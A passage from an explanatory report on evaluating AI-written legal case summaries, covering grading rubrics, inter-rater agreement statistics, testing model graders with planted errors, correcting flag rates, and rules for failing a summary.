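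The choice of graders can greatly change the result. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model's scores with the grades of two panels that had read the same 1,600 non-legal summaries. The scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the grades of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' average grades were reliable, so they were consistently grading something different rather than answering at random.

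In Harlow's case, a grader needs some knowledge of civil procedure to notice that a summary has left out the mistake about the defendant's identity, and that the ruling depends on that mistake.

Graders who know that a model wrote a summary may look harder for mistakes. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) showed raters six summaries of each document in random order, without telling them that a person had written one of them. Even when the names are hidden, graders can recognize a system that always writes twice as much as the others.

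The rubric needs separate questions because "Is the summary accurate and complete?" has no single answer when the dates are right but the reversal is missing. Here is a possible rubric for Harlow's case:

| Dimension | Question | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Which dates differ from those in the opinion? | List of errors |
| Events | Does the summary include the original suit, the expiry of the limit, the amendment and the reversal? | Yes or no for each |
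| Issue | Does it state the question that the appeal court decided? | Yes or no |
| Reasons | Does it give both of the appeal court's reasons? | Yes or no for each |
| Speakers | Which views does it attribute to the wrong court or party? | List of errors |
| Conclusion | Does it report that the amendment was in time? | Yes or no |
| Clarity | How easily could a lawyer new to the case follow it? | 1 to 5 |

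Borderline examples are the most useful for training graders. A summary might mention that Freight knew of the suit, but not that it knew before the limit expired. The graders should agree before they start on whether such a summary gives that reason. The two tax-law specialists who graded for Piccioli and colleagues wrote their guidelines together while working on a separate set of judgments. Liu and colleagues used training examples as an entrance test. They had 787 candidates grade 20 documents that an expert had already graded, and admitted only the 167 whose grades had a correlation of at least 0.65 with the expert's on every dimension.

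Having two people read everything is expensive, so some researchers do it for only part of the sample. The two Italian specialists graded the same 20 of the 50 judgments, without seeing each other's answers, and divided the other 30 between them. Dou and colleagues had three people annotate the ten longest of their 40 summaries and a fourth settle disagreements.

Graders shouldn't settle disagreements about errors by majority vote, though a vote is reasonable for matters of taste. If one lawyer notices that the summary has June where the opinion has January, two colleagues who missed it shouldn't outvote the first. It is better to have graders quote the passage that shows the error, so that someone else can check it. The original grades still matter because they are the only evidence of how well the graders agreed before discussing their answers.

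### Yes/no questions, scales, rankings and error counts

Yes/no questions suit anything with one right answer, such as whether the summary reports that the lower court's decision was reversed. They are quick to answer, and a "no" is easy to understand. But they don't give partial credit, so a summary with nine of ten important points gets the same "no" for completeness as one with none.

Rating scales can capture that difference, so they suit clarity and coverage, but one lawyer's 4 is another's 3. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had three senior law students grade GPT-5.4's reasoning about human rights cases. On a scale of 1 to 5 for thoroughness, the students were within a point of each other 87% of the time. Since most grades were near the top of the scale, that is little better than chance, and a measure similar to kappa came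 to only 0.09. All three students' average grades nevertheless put the three prompts under comparison in the same order. Scales may therefore be good enough for comparing systems even when a single summary's grade means little. (Elaraby and colleagues' two experts, who had a written definition for each grade, agreed better.)

Lawyers who rank summaries only have to decide which is better, without defining what a score of 4 means. Rankings work well for choosing between summarizers. But the best of five summaries may still report the wrong outcome, and first place in one case can't be compared with first place in another.

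Error counts give an editor something to correct. Graders need a rule for what counts as one error. If a summary says Harlow sued "on 14 June 2021, three months late", it contains two false statements but only one mistake. Error counts also work well alongside other forms of grading. The law students in the CaseSumm study both ranked summaries and counted false statements, and only the counts revealed the problem with fine-tuned Mistral.

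### Seven yes/no questions about German judgments

Steffes and colleagues built a rubric entirely from yes/no questions, which they based on the guidelines of C. H. Beck, a leading German legal publisher. They tested the rubric on guiding principles, the German courts' short statements of the law.

Five of the study's authors graded the summaries. All five had legal training, and two were fully qualified lawyers. Three of the five graded the summaries of each judgment, comparing them with the court's own guiding principles. They knew that some summaries came from a language model and others from a simpler program, but not which summaries came from which.

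The researchers used the first round, on 100 judgments, to test the questions. Each judgment had two summaries. One consisted of two sentences copied from the judgment by a program called LexRank, and the other was written by LeoLM, a small German language model that the researchers had fine-tuned. They deliberately introduced a coding error that made LeoLM sometimes repeat itself, so that the reviewers would have clear failures to find.

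The second round, on 60 new judgments, compared LexRank with two properly trained versions of LeoLM. One was trained on judgments with tags marking legal entities, such as statutes and earlier decisions. A summary passed a question if at least two of its three reviewers answered "yes".

| | LexRank | LeoLM | LeoLM with tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it intelligible? | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Is the German correct, including legal terms? | 97% | 92% | 93% |
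| Does it contain only necessary information? | 2% | 23% | 20% |
| Does it cover every legal aspect of the original? | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Does it cover at least three quarters of them (the main focus)? | 17% | 32% | 42% |
| Is it free of errors in legal reasoning? | 85% | 82% | 80% |
| Is it better than the original? | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| BERTScore | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

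The automatic scores, averaged over all 762 test judgments, differ little between systems. LeoLM with tags covered the main focus more than twice as often as LexRank, yet its ROUGE-1 score was only about 0.05 higher. The ten-point gap between the two versions of LeoLM could be chance, because it amounts to about six judgments out of 60.

The 80% for legal reasoning is probably too high. Reviewers ignored errors in any part of a summary that had no counterpart in the original, so an invented extra rule didn't count as an error. They reported separately that the models cited nonexistent decisions and legal literature. The majority vote also excluded legal errors that only one reviewer noticed, and a summary that covers little has fewer chances to contain errors.

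LexRank failed on legal reasoning in 15% of cases even though it only copied sentences from the judgment. Steffes and colleagues think this happened because it put the sentences side by side without the text between them. A summary of Harlow's case could fail in the same way if it copied Freight's argument but left out the sentence where the court rejects it.

Reviewers could also leave comments, which show where the models struggled. The models wrote good short guiding principles on one narrow point, even in a difficult field like insolvency. They did badly when a principle combined procedure with the substance of the dispute, apparently because they tended to leave out the procedure. Some summaries covered everything but replaced fixed legal terms with everyday synonyms that mean something different to a lawyer. Steffes and colleagues concluded that even the best model needed considerable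 improvement before it could be used in practice. That model was small, and current ones are far stronger.

### Why pooled agreement looks too good

In the first round, the researchers compared each pair of reviewers on all seven questions together and found kappas between 0.65 and 0.77, which they call substantial. The figures for the separate questions are mostly much lower:

| Question | "Yes" answers out of 600 | Kappa |
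|---|---|---|
| Intelligible | 591 | 1.00 |
| Correct language | 529 | 0.16 |
| Only necessary information (pertinence) | 56 | 0.11 |
| Every legal aspect (completeness) | 118 | 0.39 |
| Main focus | 273 | 0.43 |
| No error in legal reasoning (correctness) | 442 | 0.28 |
| Better than the original | 1 | 0.80 |

The drop comes mainly from how kappa corrects for chance agreement. Steffes and colleagues attribute it partly to having less data for each question, but that would make the separate figures noisier without lowering them.

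Across all seven questions, 2,010 of the 4,200 answers (48%) were "yes". Two people guessing at that rate would agree half the time. The reviewers agreed about 85% of the time, so the pooled kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or about 0.7.

Almost every summary is intelligible, and almost none is better than the court's own, so reviewers who know this can often agree by guessing. The pooled kappa counts this agreement as better than chance because it is calculated as if guessers would answer "yes" half the time on every question. Two reviewers could get a pooled kappa of 1 without reading any summaries if both answered "yes" on intelligibility, language and correctness and "no" on everything else.

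Calculating kappa separately for each question removes that credit. On pertinence, reviewers also agreed about 85% of the time, but they would have agreed 83% of the time by chance because nearly all the answers were "no". On correctness, they agreed about 72% of the time, compared with 61% by chance.

When one reviewer found an error in a summary's legal reasoning, another reviewer of the same summary also found one slightly less than half the time. When one reviewer thought a summary contained only necessary information, another agreed about one time in five. The first figure is worrying for anyone who relies on a single lawyer to certify that a summary is legally correct.

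The reviewers explained some of their disagreements. Some summaries were worded so vaguely that they could be read as either correct or incorrect. Many of the court judgments were in specialized fields that some reviewers knew better than others, so a reviewer could miss an error. When grading language, some reviewers counted LeoLM's repetitions as mistakes, while others accepted them because each repeated sentence was grammatical. A rubric that said how to grade repetition would have prevented this last disagreement.

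(The 0.80 in the last row of the table means very little. There was one "yes" in 600 answers. The figure is probably an average over the ten pairs of reviewers, with eight pairs that never disagreed counting as 1 and two counting as roughly 0.)

High raw agreement can mislead too. The law students who graded GPT-5.4's reasoning also marked whether each of four required steps was present. Any two of them agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was 0.14. Raina and colleagues correctly explain that chance agreement was very high because nearly every step was present, but this doesn't show that the students could recognize a missing step. Their figures imply that the three students never all marked the same step as missing.

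A study should give the number of "yes" and "no" answers, the raw agreement and the kappa for each question. It also helps to include some summaries with planted errors, because a good summarizer may make too few mistakes of its own to test the graders.

### Nyay-Darpan's eight measures

*Nyay-Darpan* (Bhattacharyya, Kashid and colleagues, 2025) used both scales and yes/no questions. Its system summarizes Indian consumer disputes from the complaint and the other side's written reply, before any ruling. Legal experts recommended eight measures, and a team of practitioners, academics and law graduates graded 150 summaries from each model. The table shows two of the models, both with about eight billion parameters. Scores for the yes/no measures are the share of "yes" answers.

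| Measure | What the grader judges | Scale | Llama 3.1 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overview accuracy | Are dates, amounts, parties and major facts right? | 1–5 | 4.25 | 4.15 |
| Oversimplification | Does the overview keep the product, the problem, the damage and the claims? | 1–5 | 4.19 | 3.95 |
| Overview retrieval | Does it include all the critical facts? | 1–5 | 3.14 | 3.05 |
| Issue accuracy | Do the issues follow from the facts and claims? | 1–5 | 3.50 | 3.25 |
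| Evidence accuracy | Is the evidence complete, with nothing invented? | Yes/no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Issue format | Are the issues in a numbered list that separates the two sides? | Yes/no | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Sector | Is the type of business right? | Yes/no | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Relief accuracy | Are the remedies the ones in the case file? | Yes/no | 0.75 | 0.10 |

The last row supports asking separate questions, because a single overall grade could easily have hidden Ministral's errors on remedies. Only a tenth of its summaries had the remedies right, although its overview accuracy was close to Llama's and its BERTScore was nearly the same (96.7 against 97.3 out of 100).

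Overview accuracy is one of the few expert measures that explicitly include dates, but it scores them together with everything else. A grader gives a 4 for "minor factual errors" and a 2 for major ones. If a summary gives the date of Harlow's lawsuit as March 2021 instead of January, two graders could reasonably give different scores, so dates need a separate question.

The text of *Nyay-Darpan* reports averages above 4 on all four scales, but its table lists two of them as 3.14 and 3.50. The experts only had time for one round of grading, so nobody knows how well they agreed with each other. A model grader matched the experts better on the yes/no questions (correlations of 0.70 to 0.86) than on the scales (0.43 to 0.52), which is some evidence in favour of the yes/no questions.

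### Fact lists for checking depositions

Graders spend much of their time finding the passage that confirms or contradicts a statement. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* presents a prototype that addresses this for depositions, the sworn testimony witnesses give before trial. Researchers at the University of New Hampshire and the legal software company Nextpoint built it so that users can click a citation in the list of extracted facts to go to the passage in the transcript.

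The tool helps lawyers choose between two summaries or correct one. A lawyer choosing between summaries sees them side by side, with shared facts in green and facts that only one contains in blue or yellow. A separate list shows facts missing from both. A lawyer correcting a summary sees the transcript on one side and suspected problems on the other, including missing facts and citations that don't fully support the text. The tool suggests changes for the lawyer to make.

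The researchers set up the tool with nine public transcripts from civil lawsuits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the summaries and Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model, checked them. The researchers report no test with lawyers or other users, so they have no findings on whether the tool saves time or helps people catch more errors. They cite an earlier experiment in which highlighting the source text reduced legal experts' editing time and increased their trust, though more trust is an improvement only if the highlighting is right.

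The same design would work for grading court summaries, using a list of the opinion's dates, events and reasons that a person has checked for gaps.

### Grades for current models

Nobody seems to have published a study in which lawyers grade case summaries by the strongest models of 2026. Piccioli and colleagues come close, since their specialists graded a model's account of each issue in real judgments. But they used DeepSeek V3, an older model, because it could process over 300,000 judgments for about $1,150.

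The law students graded GPT-5.4 on a different task, in which the model read the facts of a case and reasoned about how the European Court of Human Rights should rule. Its average grade for thoroughness was between 3.95 and 4.45 out of 5, depending on the prompt. It repeatedly relied too much on the findings of national courts, including some that a higher court had overturned, which would also be a fault in a summary. In a Turkish case about material sent to a prisoner, it gave weight to a lower court's finding that the restriction was unlawful, although Turkey's Constitutional Court had reversed that finding. A summarizer with the same fault would treat the dismissal in Harlow's case as good law.

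Liu and colleagues tested summaries by the recent models GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. One of their five collections contains legal texts, but these are EU laws, not court decisions. Each law has an official summary in 24 languages, and raters graded summaries of 30 laws per language.

The raters preferred the official summaries for their content. On a subset of 24 laws, the official summaries scored 0.45 points higher than the models' average for informativeness and 0.38 higher for faithfulness, on a five-point scale. The models were slightly ahead on coherence (by 0.05) and conciseness (by 0.10). The researchers wondered whether the models had seen the official summaries in training, so they had people write new ones without using AI. The human lead grew slightly, to 0.51 for informativeness and 0.44 for faithfulness.

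These results suggest that recent models still leave out or distort some content when they summarize legal texts, and that readers can miss these problems when the prose is good. They don't show how a lawyer would grade the summaries, because the raters were crowdworkers, native speakers of each language. A single expert in EU law supplied the practice grades for the legal texts.

Agreement among these raters was high on the four legal scales, between 0.73 and 0.81 on a measure where 1 is perfect. It can't be fairly compared with agreement among the German lawyers, which was far lower on most questions, because Liu and colleagues selected for agreement. They admitted only people who graded like the expert, reminded them of the guidelines whenever agreement fell and, before calculating the final figures, excluded anyone who had drifted too far from the others. Some of that is good training,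 but excluding people who disagree raises agreement whether or not they were wrong, and one of them might be the only grader who had noticed an error.

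## Testing a model grader before relying on it

Few projects can pay two lawyers to read every summary, so many use a model grader, a language model that scores the summaries. Testing the grader on summaries with known errors is a better way to find out how good it is than reading its explanations, which are as fluent for wrong grades as for right ones.

### Setting up the grader

A model grader, like a lawyer grading the same summary, needs the court's opinion to judge accuracy and a reference summary or checked list to judge coverage. It also needs to answer one question at a time. Even then, it may score a different quality from the one it was asked about, as G-Eval did in the CaseSumm study when scoring summaries for irrelevant material.

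Its answers should have a fixed form and include quotations. Here is an example from Harlow's case:

| Field | Grader's answer |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the summary give the right date for Harlow's original suit? |
| Words in the summary | "Harlow sued on 14 June 2021" |
| Words in the opinion | "Harlow filed the complaint on 14 January 2021" |
| Label (correct, wrong, missing or can't tell) | Wrong |

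A program can then search both texts for the quotations, which exposes a grader that makes up its evidence.

Researchers differ in how much explanation they ask a grader to give. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, told their grader to return only a 1 or a 0. These grades are easy to count, but nobody can see why one is wrong. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, asked their graders to name the false claim and the passage that contradicts it. When the graders flagged an error, they cited a relevant passage at least 94% of the time.

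The grader also shouldn't be told which model wrote the text. *LEGALSCOPE* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed its grader one answer at a time, without the model's name or any earlier scores.

### How graders go wrong

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) lists a preference for long answers among the known biases of model graders. In the paper's experiment, the grader gave its highest mark to the longest of three texts, which human examiners had placed second. One case is weak evidence, but an evaluator can easily test for the bias by adding true but useless sentences to a summary and checking whether its accuracy grade goes up.

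A model grader may favour text it wrote itself, though the effect seems small when the task is to check facts. Selvam and Ghosh had GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answer questions from source passages and then grade all the answers, including their own. The model that wrote an answer caught planted errors in it 0.5 percentage points less often than the other two did, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points less often to 1.7 points more often.

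The effect could be larger when the grader scores the quality of an argument. When Han and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to grade legal arguments, it scored GPT-5.4 Mini's answers 15 points higher than lawyers did on a 100-point scale, and Gemini 3 Flash's about 12 points lower. Favouritism could explain only part of this, because GPT-5.5 also scored two Qwen models 8 or 9 points higher than the lawyers did.

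Chae and colleagues describe two problems, vague answers and extra detail, in a Korean study of questions about fire-safety regulations rather than case summaries. GPT-4o graded its own answers by comparing them with official answers from the National Fire Agency, and two of the researchers checked its grades.

| | People marked it correct | People marked it incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader marked it correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
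| Grader marked it incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The grader, GPT-4o, agreed with the people on 88.3% of its own answers. When it disagreed, it was usually too strict. It rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct (10.8 ÷ 72.0) but accepted only 3% of those they considered incorrect (0.9 ÷ 28.0).

Most of the wrongly rejected answers gave more specific detail than the official answer, which was often short. The human graders had the regulations in front of them and could see that the detail was right, but the model grader's prompt contained only the question and the two answers. The few wrongly accepted answers tended to be generic and to leave out a necessary name, such as the Ministry of National Defense.

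A grader of summaries could make the same mistakes. It might mark a summary down for including a true reason that the reference summary lacks, yet pass one that says "the amendment was in time because of what the parties knew", which doesn't specify who knew what. Giving the grader the court's opinion and putting the required detail in the question should help: "Does the summary say that Freight knew of the suit before the limit expired?"

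### A test with known errors

A reasonable test has five steps:

1. Have lawyers label a sample of ordinary summaries, one item at a time.
2. Plant errors in copies of summaries that the lawyers found correct.
3. Run the grader on everything, without telling it which copies have errors.
4. For each dimension, calculate the *detection rate* (the share of wrong items that it flags) and the *false-alarm rate* (the share of right items that it flags).
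5. Run it several more times on the same summaries.

The ordinary summaries show how the grader handles the errors that models really make, and the planted errors supply enough examples to measure. Here are some that would suit Harlow's case:

| Dimension | Planted error |
|---|---|
| Dates | 14 January 2021 becomes 14 June 2021 |
| Dates | The expiry of the limit and the amendment trade dates |
| Events | The reversal disappears, along with every later mention of it |
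| Reasons | "Harlow amended promptly" replaces the mistake about identity |
| Speakers | Freight's claim that it never knew of the suit becomes a finding of the court |
| Conclusion | The appeal court finds the amendment late |

Each dimension needs its own rates because a grader can be good at one and poor at another. GAVEL's graders, for example, were good at matching lists of rulings but bad at rating style. The graders that Fox and colleagues tested detected altered facts far better than missing ones.

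Selvam and Ghosh planted their errors in the sources instead. They took general questions with source passages and changed one fact in the passages, such as a date, a number or the winner of a trial. Models answered from the altered passages, and graders checked the answers against the originals. Checking these answers against a source is similar to checking case summaries, though this study didn't test case summarization either. One advantage of planting errors this way is that the model writes the false statement in its own words.

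In the 275 cases that passed the researchers' checks, the graders flagged 84.6% of the answers that adopted the false fact. They flagged only 66.7% of the answers that gave both the false fact and the true one. A summary that dates Harlow's suit to January in one paragraph and June in another may therefore be harder to catch than one that gives the wrong date throughout.

Most of the apparent false alarms were correct. One person reviewed 25 flags on answers that had avoided the planted error and found that 22 were for other real errors. Two more came from mislabelled answers, one was unclear, and none was definitely a false alarm. Anyone running such a test should therefore check apparent false alarms before counting them, since a summary that a lawyer has approved may still contain a mistake.

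Testing a grader on more errors gives a more precise estimate of its detection rate. If it catches 16 of 20 wrong dates, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%. If it catches 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%.

**Repeat runs.** Han and colleagues had their grader score the same 200 answers five times, on a scale of 0 to 4. The table gives the share of answers that got the same score every time, and the range of the average score, converted to a scale of 100.

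| What the grader scored | Same score in all five runs | Average score across the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the legal sources cited | 57.5% | 69.0–70.1 |
| Keeping to the facts and instructions | 45.0% | 67.1–70.6 |
| Validity of the argument | 67.5% | 73.0–74.6 |

The average scores hardly changed, but the scores for individual answers often did. About a quarter of the answers received scores at least two points apart for keeping to the facts and instructions. When scores for the same answer differ, they can't all be right, though consistent scores can also be wrong.

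The wording of the grader's instructions also has a large effect on its scores. Han and colleagues tried three successive versions of their scoring rules on the same 200 answers, and the average scores were 76.8, 56.3 and 71.3. One of the lawyers gave the answers an average of 75.5, which is closest to the first version's score. But the researchers had rejected that version because it gave high marks to fluent answers that missed key constraints, so matching the lawyers' average isn't enough to show that a grader is reliable. It makes sense to adjust the instructions on one set of summaries and measure the error rates on another, because otherwise the grader will look better than it is.

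### From flagged dates to wrong dates

A grader flags some correct dates and misses some wrong ones, so the share it flags can differ from the share that are wrong. Once the test has measured both error rates, a simple formula corrects for them.

Suppose a grader flags 12% of the dates in a large batch of summaries. In testing, it caught 80% of wrong dates and passed 95% of right ones, so its false-alarm rate is 5%. If e is the true share of wrong dates, then

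0.12 = 0.80 × e + 0.05 × (1 − e)

The first term is the wrong dates that it catches, and the second is the right dates that it flags by mistake. Solving for e gives

e = (0.12 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.093

So about 9.3% of the dates are wrong. In general:

true error rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model graders, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the form above.

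In an example with 1,500 dates, 140 are wrong. The grader flags 112 of these and misses 28. It also flags 68 of the 1,360 correct dates. In all, it flags 180 dates, or 12% of the total, and more than a third of those flags are false alarms.

If the test used 100 wrong dates and 100 right ones, the 95% confidence interval for the 9.3% estimate runs from roughly 4% to 15%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because it applies to every right date and most dates are right. Testing 500 right dates instead of 100 would narrow the interval to about 6% to 13%, whereas adding 400 wrong dates would barely change it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for calculating such intervals and for dividing up the human labelling to narrow them.

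*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable as the denominator approaches zero, which happens when the grader flags wrong dates only slightly more often than right ones. If a grader flags 30% of wrong dates and 25% of right ones, the denominator is 0.05, and a one-point change in the overall flag rate moves the estimate by 20 points.

A grader that flags nothing is even worse, because no correction can recover the true rate. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, a grader reported no defects where people confirmed 23, and the formula can only give zero or less in that case. The study's other corrections are only rough, because it measured detection rates per defect pattern but flag rates per conversation turn. Similarly, correcting a count of flagged dates requires a detection rate per date,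 not per summary.

The formula also assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the formula to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether reviewers of scientific papers had made similar points. In a test, GPT-5.4 recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The test had no pairs from two human reviewers, so the researchers had to assume that the rates would hold for those too. When the grader checks summaries, a new summarizer may make subtler mistakes than the one used in the test. The grader would then miss more of them, and the corrected error rate would be too low.

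### What tests on legal work found

None of the following studies tested a grader on summaries of court decisions, but all of them used legal writing.

Han and colleagues tested a model grader on legal argument rather than case summarization. Models argued for or against a court's treatment of an issue, using facts from Chinese judgments. Two practising lawyers scored 280 answers, ten from each of 28 models. The grader's scores correlated with the lawyers' at only 0.31 for single answers, but at 0.70 when the scores were averaged for each model.

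Even the 0.70 correlation may overstate how well the grader agrees with the lawyers. The correlation between the two *rankings* of the models was 0.46, which suggests that a few very weak models account for much of the higher figure. The lawyers scored Llama 3.1 8B at 40.8 out of 100 and every other model at 58.8 or higher. Gemini 3 Flash ranked 15 places higher with the lawyers than with the grader, and Qwen3 Max Thinking ranked 15 places lower.

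In *AppellateGen*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write appeal judgments from the first court's judgment and any new facts, which again is not case summarization. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the results from 0 to 5 on four dimensions, and four legal experts reviewed 50 cases. Its scores' correlations with the experts' were 0.77 for the verdict, 0.71 for reasoning, 0.63 for use of the law and 0.45 for the facts. Agreement was probably highest on the verdict because the grader was given the real outcome and had to give zero if the model affirmed where the court had reversed. The low correlation for facts is discouraging for checking dates and events, though scoring all the facts together is a much vaguer task than checking whether one date is right.

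In *BRIEFME*, Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tested o3-mini as a grader of section headings for briefs, the documents in which lawyers argue their side to the US Supreme Court. A heading condenses an argument, but writing one is a different task from summarizing a case. The researchers planned to compare the grader with human experts, but the experts often disagreed with each other, and some gave such generic reasons that the researchers suspected them of using AI.

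One of the paper's authors therefore rated how fair each score was, from 1 to 5, without knowing whether a person or the model had given it. The grader averaged 4.6 on headings for a given section and 4.9 on headings missing from a table of contents. The human assessors averaged between 2.4 and 4.2 on the first task and between 3.1 and 4.3 on the second. This shows that one person who had helped to build the test thought the grader scored more fairly than some unreliable human assessors. That person also read the justification for each score, and models are good at writing justifications, which may have raised the grader's ratings.

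The Polish study by Karp and colleagues had the worst result. Three models took the written exam for members of the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The exam required them to write a judgment rather than summarize a case. The official examiners marked the three judgments, and so did GPT-4o, using the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Model that wrote the judgment | Law and facts, examiners (of 90) | Law and facts, GPT-4o | Language, examiners (of 10) | Language, GPT-4o | Total, examiners | Total, GPT-4o |
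|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 80 | 7 | 8 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 82 | 7 | 8 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50. GPT-4o came close to the examiners on language but not on substance. The examiners gave each of the three judgments 0 out of 30 for use of legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave each 28. The examiners thought GPT-4.1's text looked legitimate until they read it carefully. The study used only three texts on one case and a grader from 2024, so it shows how large a grader's error can be but not how often such errors happen.

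### Why the results differ

Model graders do better when they have a specific answer to compare with. The clearest evidence comes from *LEGALSCOPE*, where the same grader also scored 2,240 answers to legal exam questions that had reference answers. Its correlation with human reviewers there was 0.91 for single answers, compared with 0.31 for open-ended arguments.

Giving the grader a reference isn't enough, since the Polish grader had one too. The difference may lie in what each grader was asked to do. Chae and colleagues asked theirs whether a short answer agreed with an official one, while Karp and colleagues asked theirs to award up to 30 points for the legal provisions in an entire judgment. A grader can award 28 points without checking any particular provision.

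Agreement between human raters also varies. The two Korean raters, who were checking against an official answer, agreed with a kappa of 0.88. The two lawyers in *LEGALSCOPE* had kappas of 0.56 to 0.68, so some of the grader's disagreement with them reflects the difficulty of the task. That difficulty probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement, because the two lawyers' average scores for the models had a correlation of 0.84.

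The figures also measure different things. Correlation doesn't measure how strict a grader is, and strictness differed between graders in the ARC study too. A grader that gave every exam 50 points more than the Polish examiners did would correlate perfectly with them but pass people who should fail. Raw agreement can be high just because nearly all the answers are the same, as happened when law students graded GPT-5.4's reasoning.

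### Ranking summarizers and clearing a summary

Suppose the grader with the 80% detection rate compares two summarizers, one with 6% of its dates wrong and the other with 12%. It will flag about 9.5% of the first one's dates and 14% of the second one's. With 1,500 dates from each, it will almost certainly rank them correctly, because its random mistakes largely cancel out. This is presumably why averaging ten answers per model raised the correlation in *LEGALSCOPE* so much.

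Averaging scores over many summaries doesn't remove a consistent bias. A grader that scores one model's style too low will do so in every summary, and more summaries will only make the wrong ranking look more certain. The grader's detection and false-alarm rates should therefore be similar for every summarizer in the comparison.

The grader's errors can't be averaged out when it judges a single summary. Suppose each summary in the batch with 9.3% wrong dates has six dates, and the errors are independent. About 44% of the summaries then contain at least one wrong date. Of the 1,320 dates that the grader passes, 28 (2.1%) are wrong, so when it passes all six dates in a summary, there is about a 12% chance that at least one is wrong. It will also flag at least one date in about a quarter of the summaries that have no wrong dates.

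## Deciding whether a summary is good enough to use

After counting a summary's wrong dates, missing events and missing reasons, someone still has to decide whether to use it. It is safer to first reject any summary with an error serious enough to rule it out, and to use average scores only to compare the rest, because a summary with a disastrous error can still have the best average.

### A scorecard for three summaries

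Suppose three models summarize the opinion in Harlow's case:

- The fluent summary is a pleasure to read and has all six events, but in it Harlow sues on 14 June 2021 instead of 14 January.
- The incomplete summary has no false statements but never mentions the amendment. Harlow sues Dunmore Holdings, the limit expires, the trial court dismisses the claim as late, and the appeal court reverses because Freight knew of the suit in time and naming Holdings was a mistake.
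- The plain summary has everything, in short, flat sentences that read like a list.

The scorecard converts each result to a score out of 100 and gives all four rows equal weight.

| | Fluent | Incomplete | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates that are right | 5 of 6 (83) | 5 of 5 (100) | 6 of 6 (100) |
| Events included | 6 of 6 (100) | 5 of 6 (83) | 6 of 6 (100) |
| Issue, two reasons and conclusion | 4 of 4 (100) | 3 of 4 (75) | 4 of 4 (100) |
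| Clarity | 5 of 5 (100) | 4 of 5 (80) | 3 of 5 (60) |
| Average | 96 | 85 | 90 |

(The incomplete summary loses a point in the third row because it can't state the issue without mentioning the amendment.)

The fluent summary comes first, although it is the only one with a false statement, and that statement makes nonsense of the case.

Changing the weights helps only a little. If clarity counts for 10% and the other rows for 30% each, the plain summary leads by 96 to 95. But in a longer case, with 20 dates in each summary, one wrong date would lower the fluent summary's score by only 1.5 points, to 98.5, and it would lead again. Any weighted average has this weakness, including GAVEL's combined score.

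### Errors that fail a summary

The remedy is to extend the rule about required events to the other dimensions. A summary of Harlow's case should fail if it has any of these errors:

- the wrong outcome
- a wrong date that changes whether a claim was in time, or the order of the decisive events
- a missing required event
- an invented event that would change the outcome
- a reason that the court never gave, or a party's rejected argument presented as the court's view

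The fluent summary fails because its date is wrong, and the incomplete one fails because it omits the amendment. The plain summary passes, and its mediocre clarity score is only a reason to edit it. A summary that dated a dismissal 19 September instead of 9 September would need correcting but would not fail for that error.

Evaluators should write these rules before they see any summaries. Otherwise, someone who likes a fluent summary can easily decide that the month doesn't matter.

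A summary that fails may still be usable once corrected. Changing one word would make the fluent summary the best of the three, and adding a sentence or two about the amendment would fix the incomplete one. A law firm with one summary can make such corrections, but a publisher with hundreds of thousands can't, so it has to judge the summarizer by its *failure rate*, the share of its summaries with at least one of these errors.

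### How the use changes the standard

How low the failure rate has to be depends mostly on whether readers will open the opinion.

| Use | Most harmful errors | A reasonable standard |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cases to read | Anything that makes a relevant case look irrelevant | Test a sample, and link every summary to its opinion |
| Briefing a judge | A rejected argument presented as fact, or one side's case left out | A person checks every statement against the documents |
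| Publishing to the public | A wrong outcome, or a rule stated too broadly | Test a larger sample, require a lower failure rate, and correct errors that readers report |
| Relying on the summary alone | Any error on the list above | A lawyer checks every date, event and reason in that summary |

An error that is serious for one use may be tolerable for another. For a lawyer looking for cases about late amendments, the fluent summary, despite its false statement, is more useful than the incomplete one. The lawyer could find Harlow's case through the fluent summary, open the opinion and see the right date. The incomplete summary would probably not come up in the search, because it never mentions an amendment.

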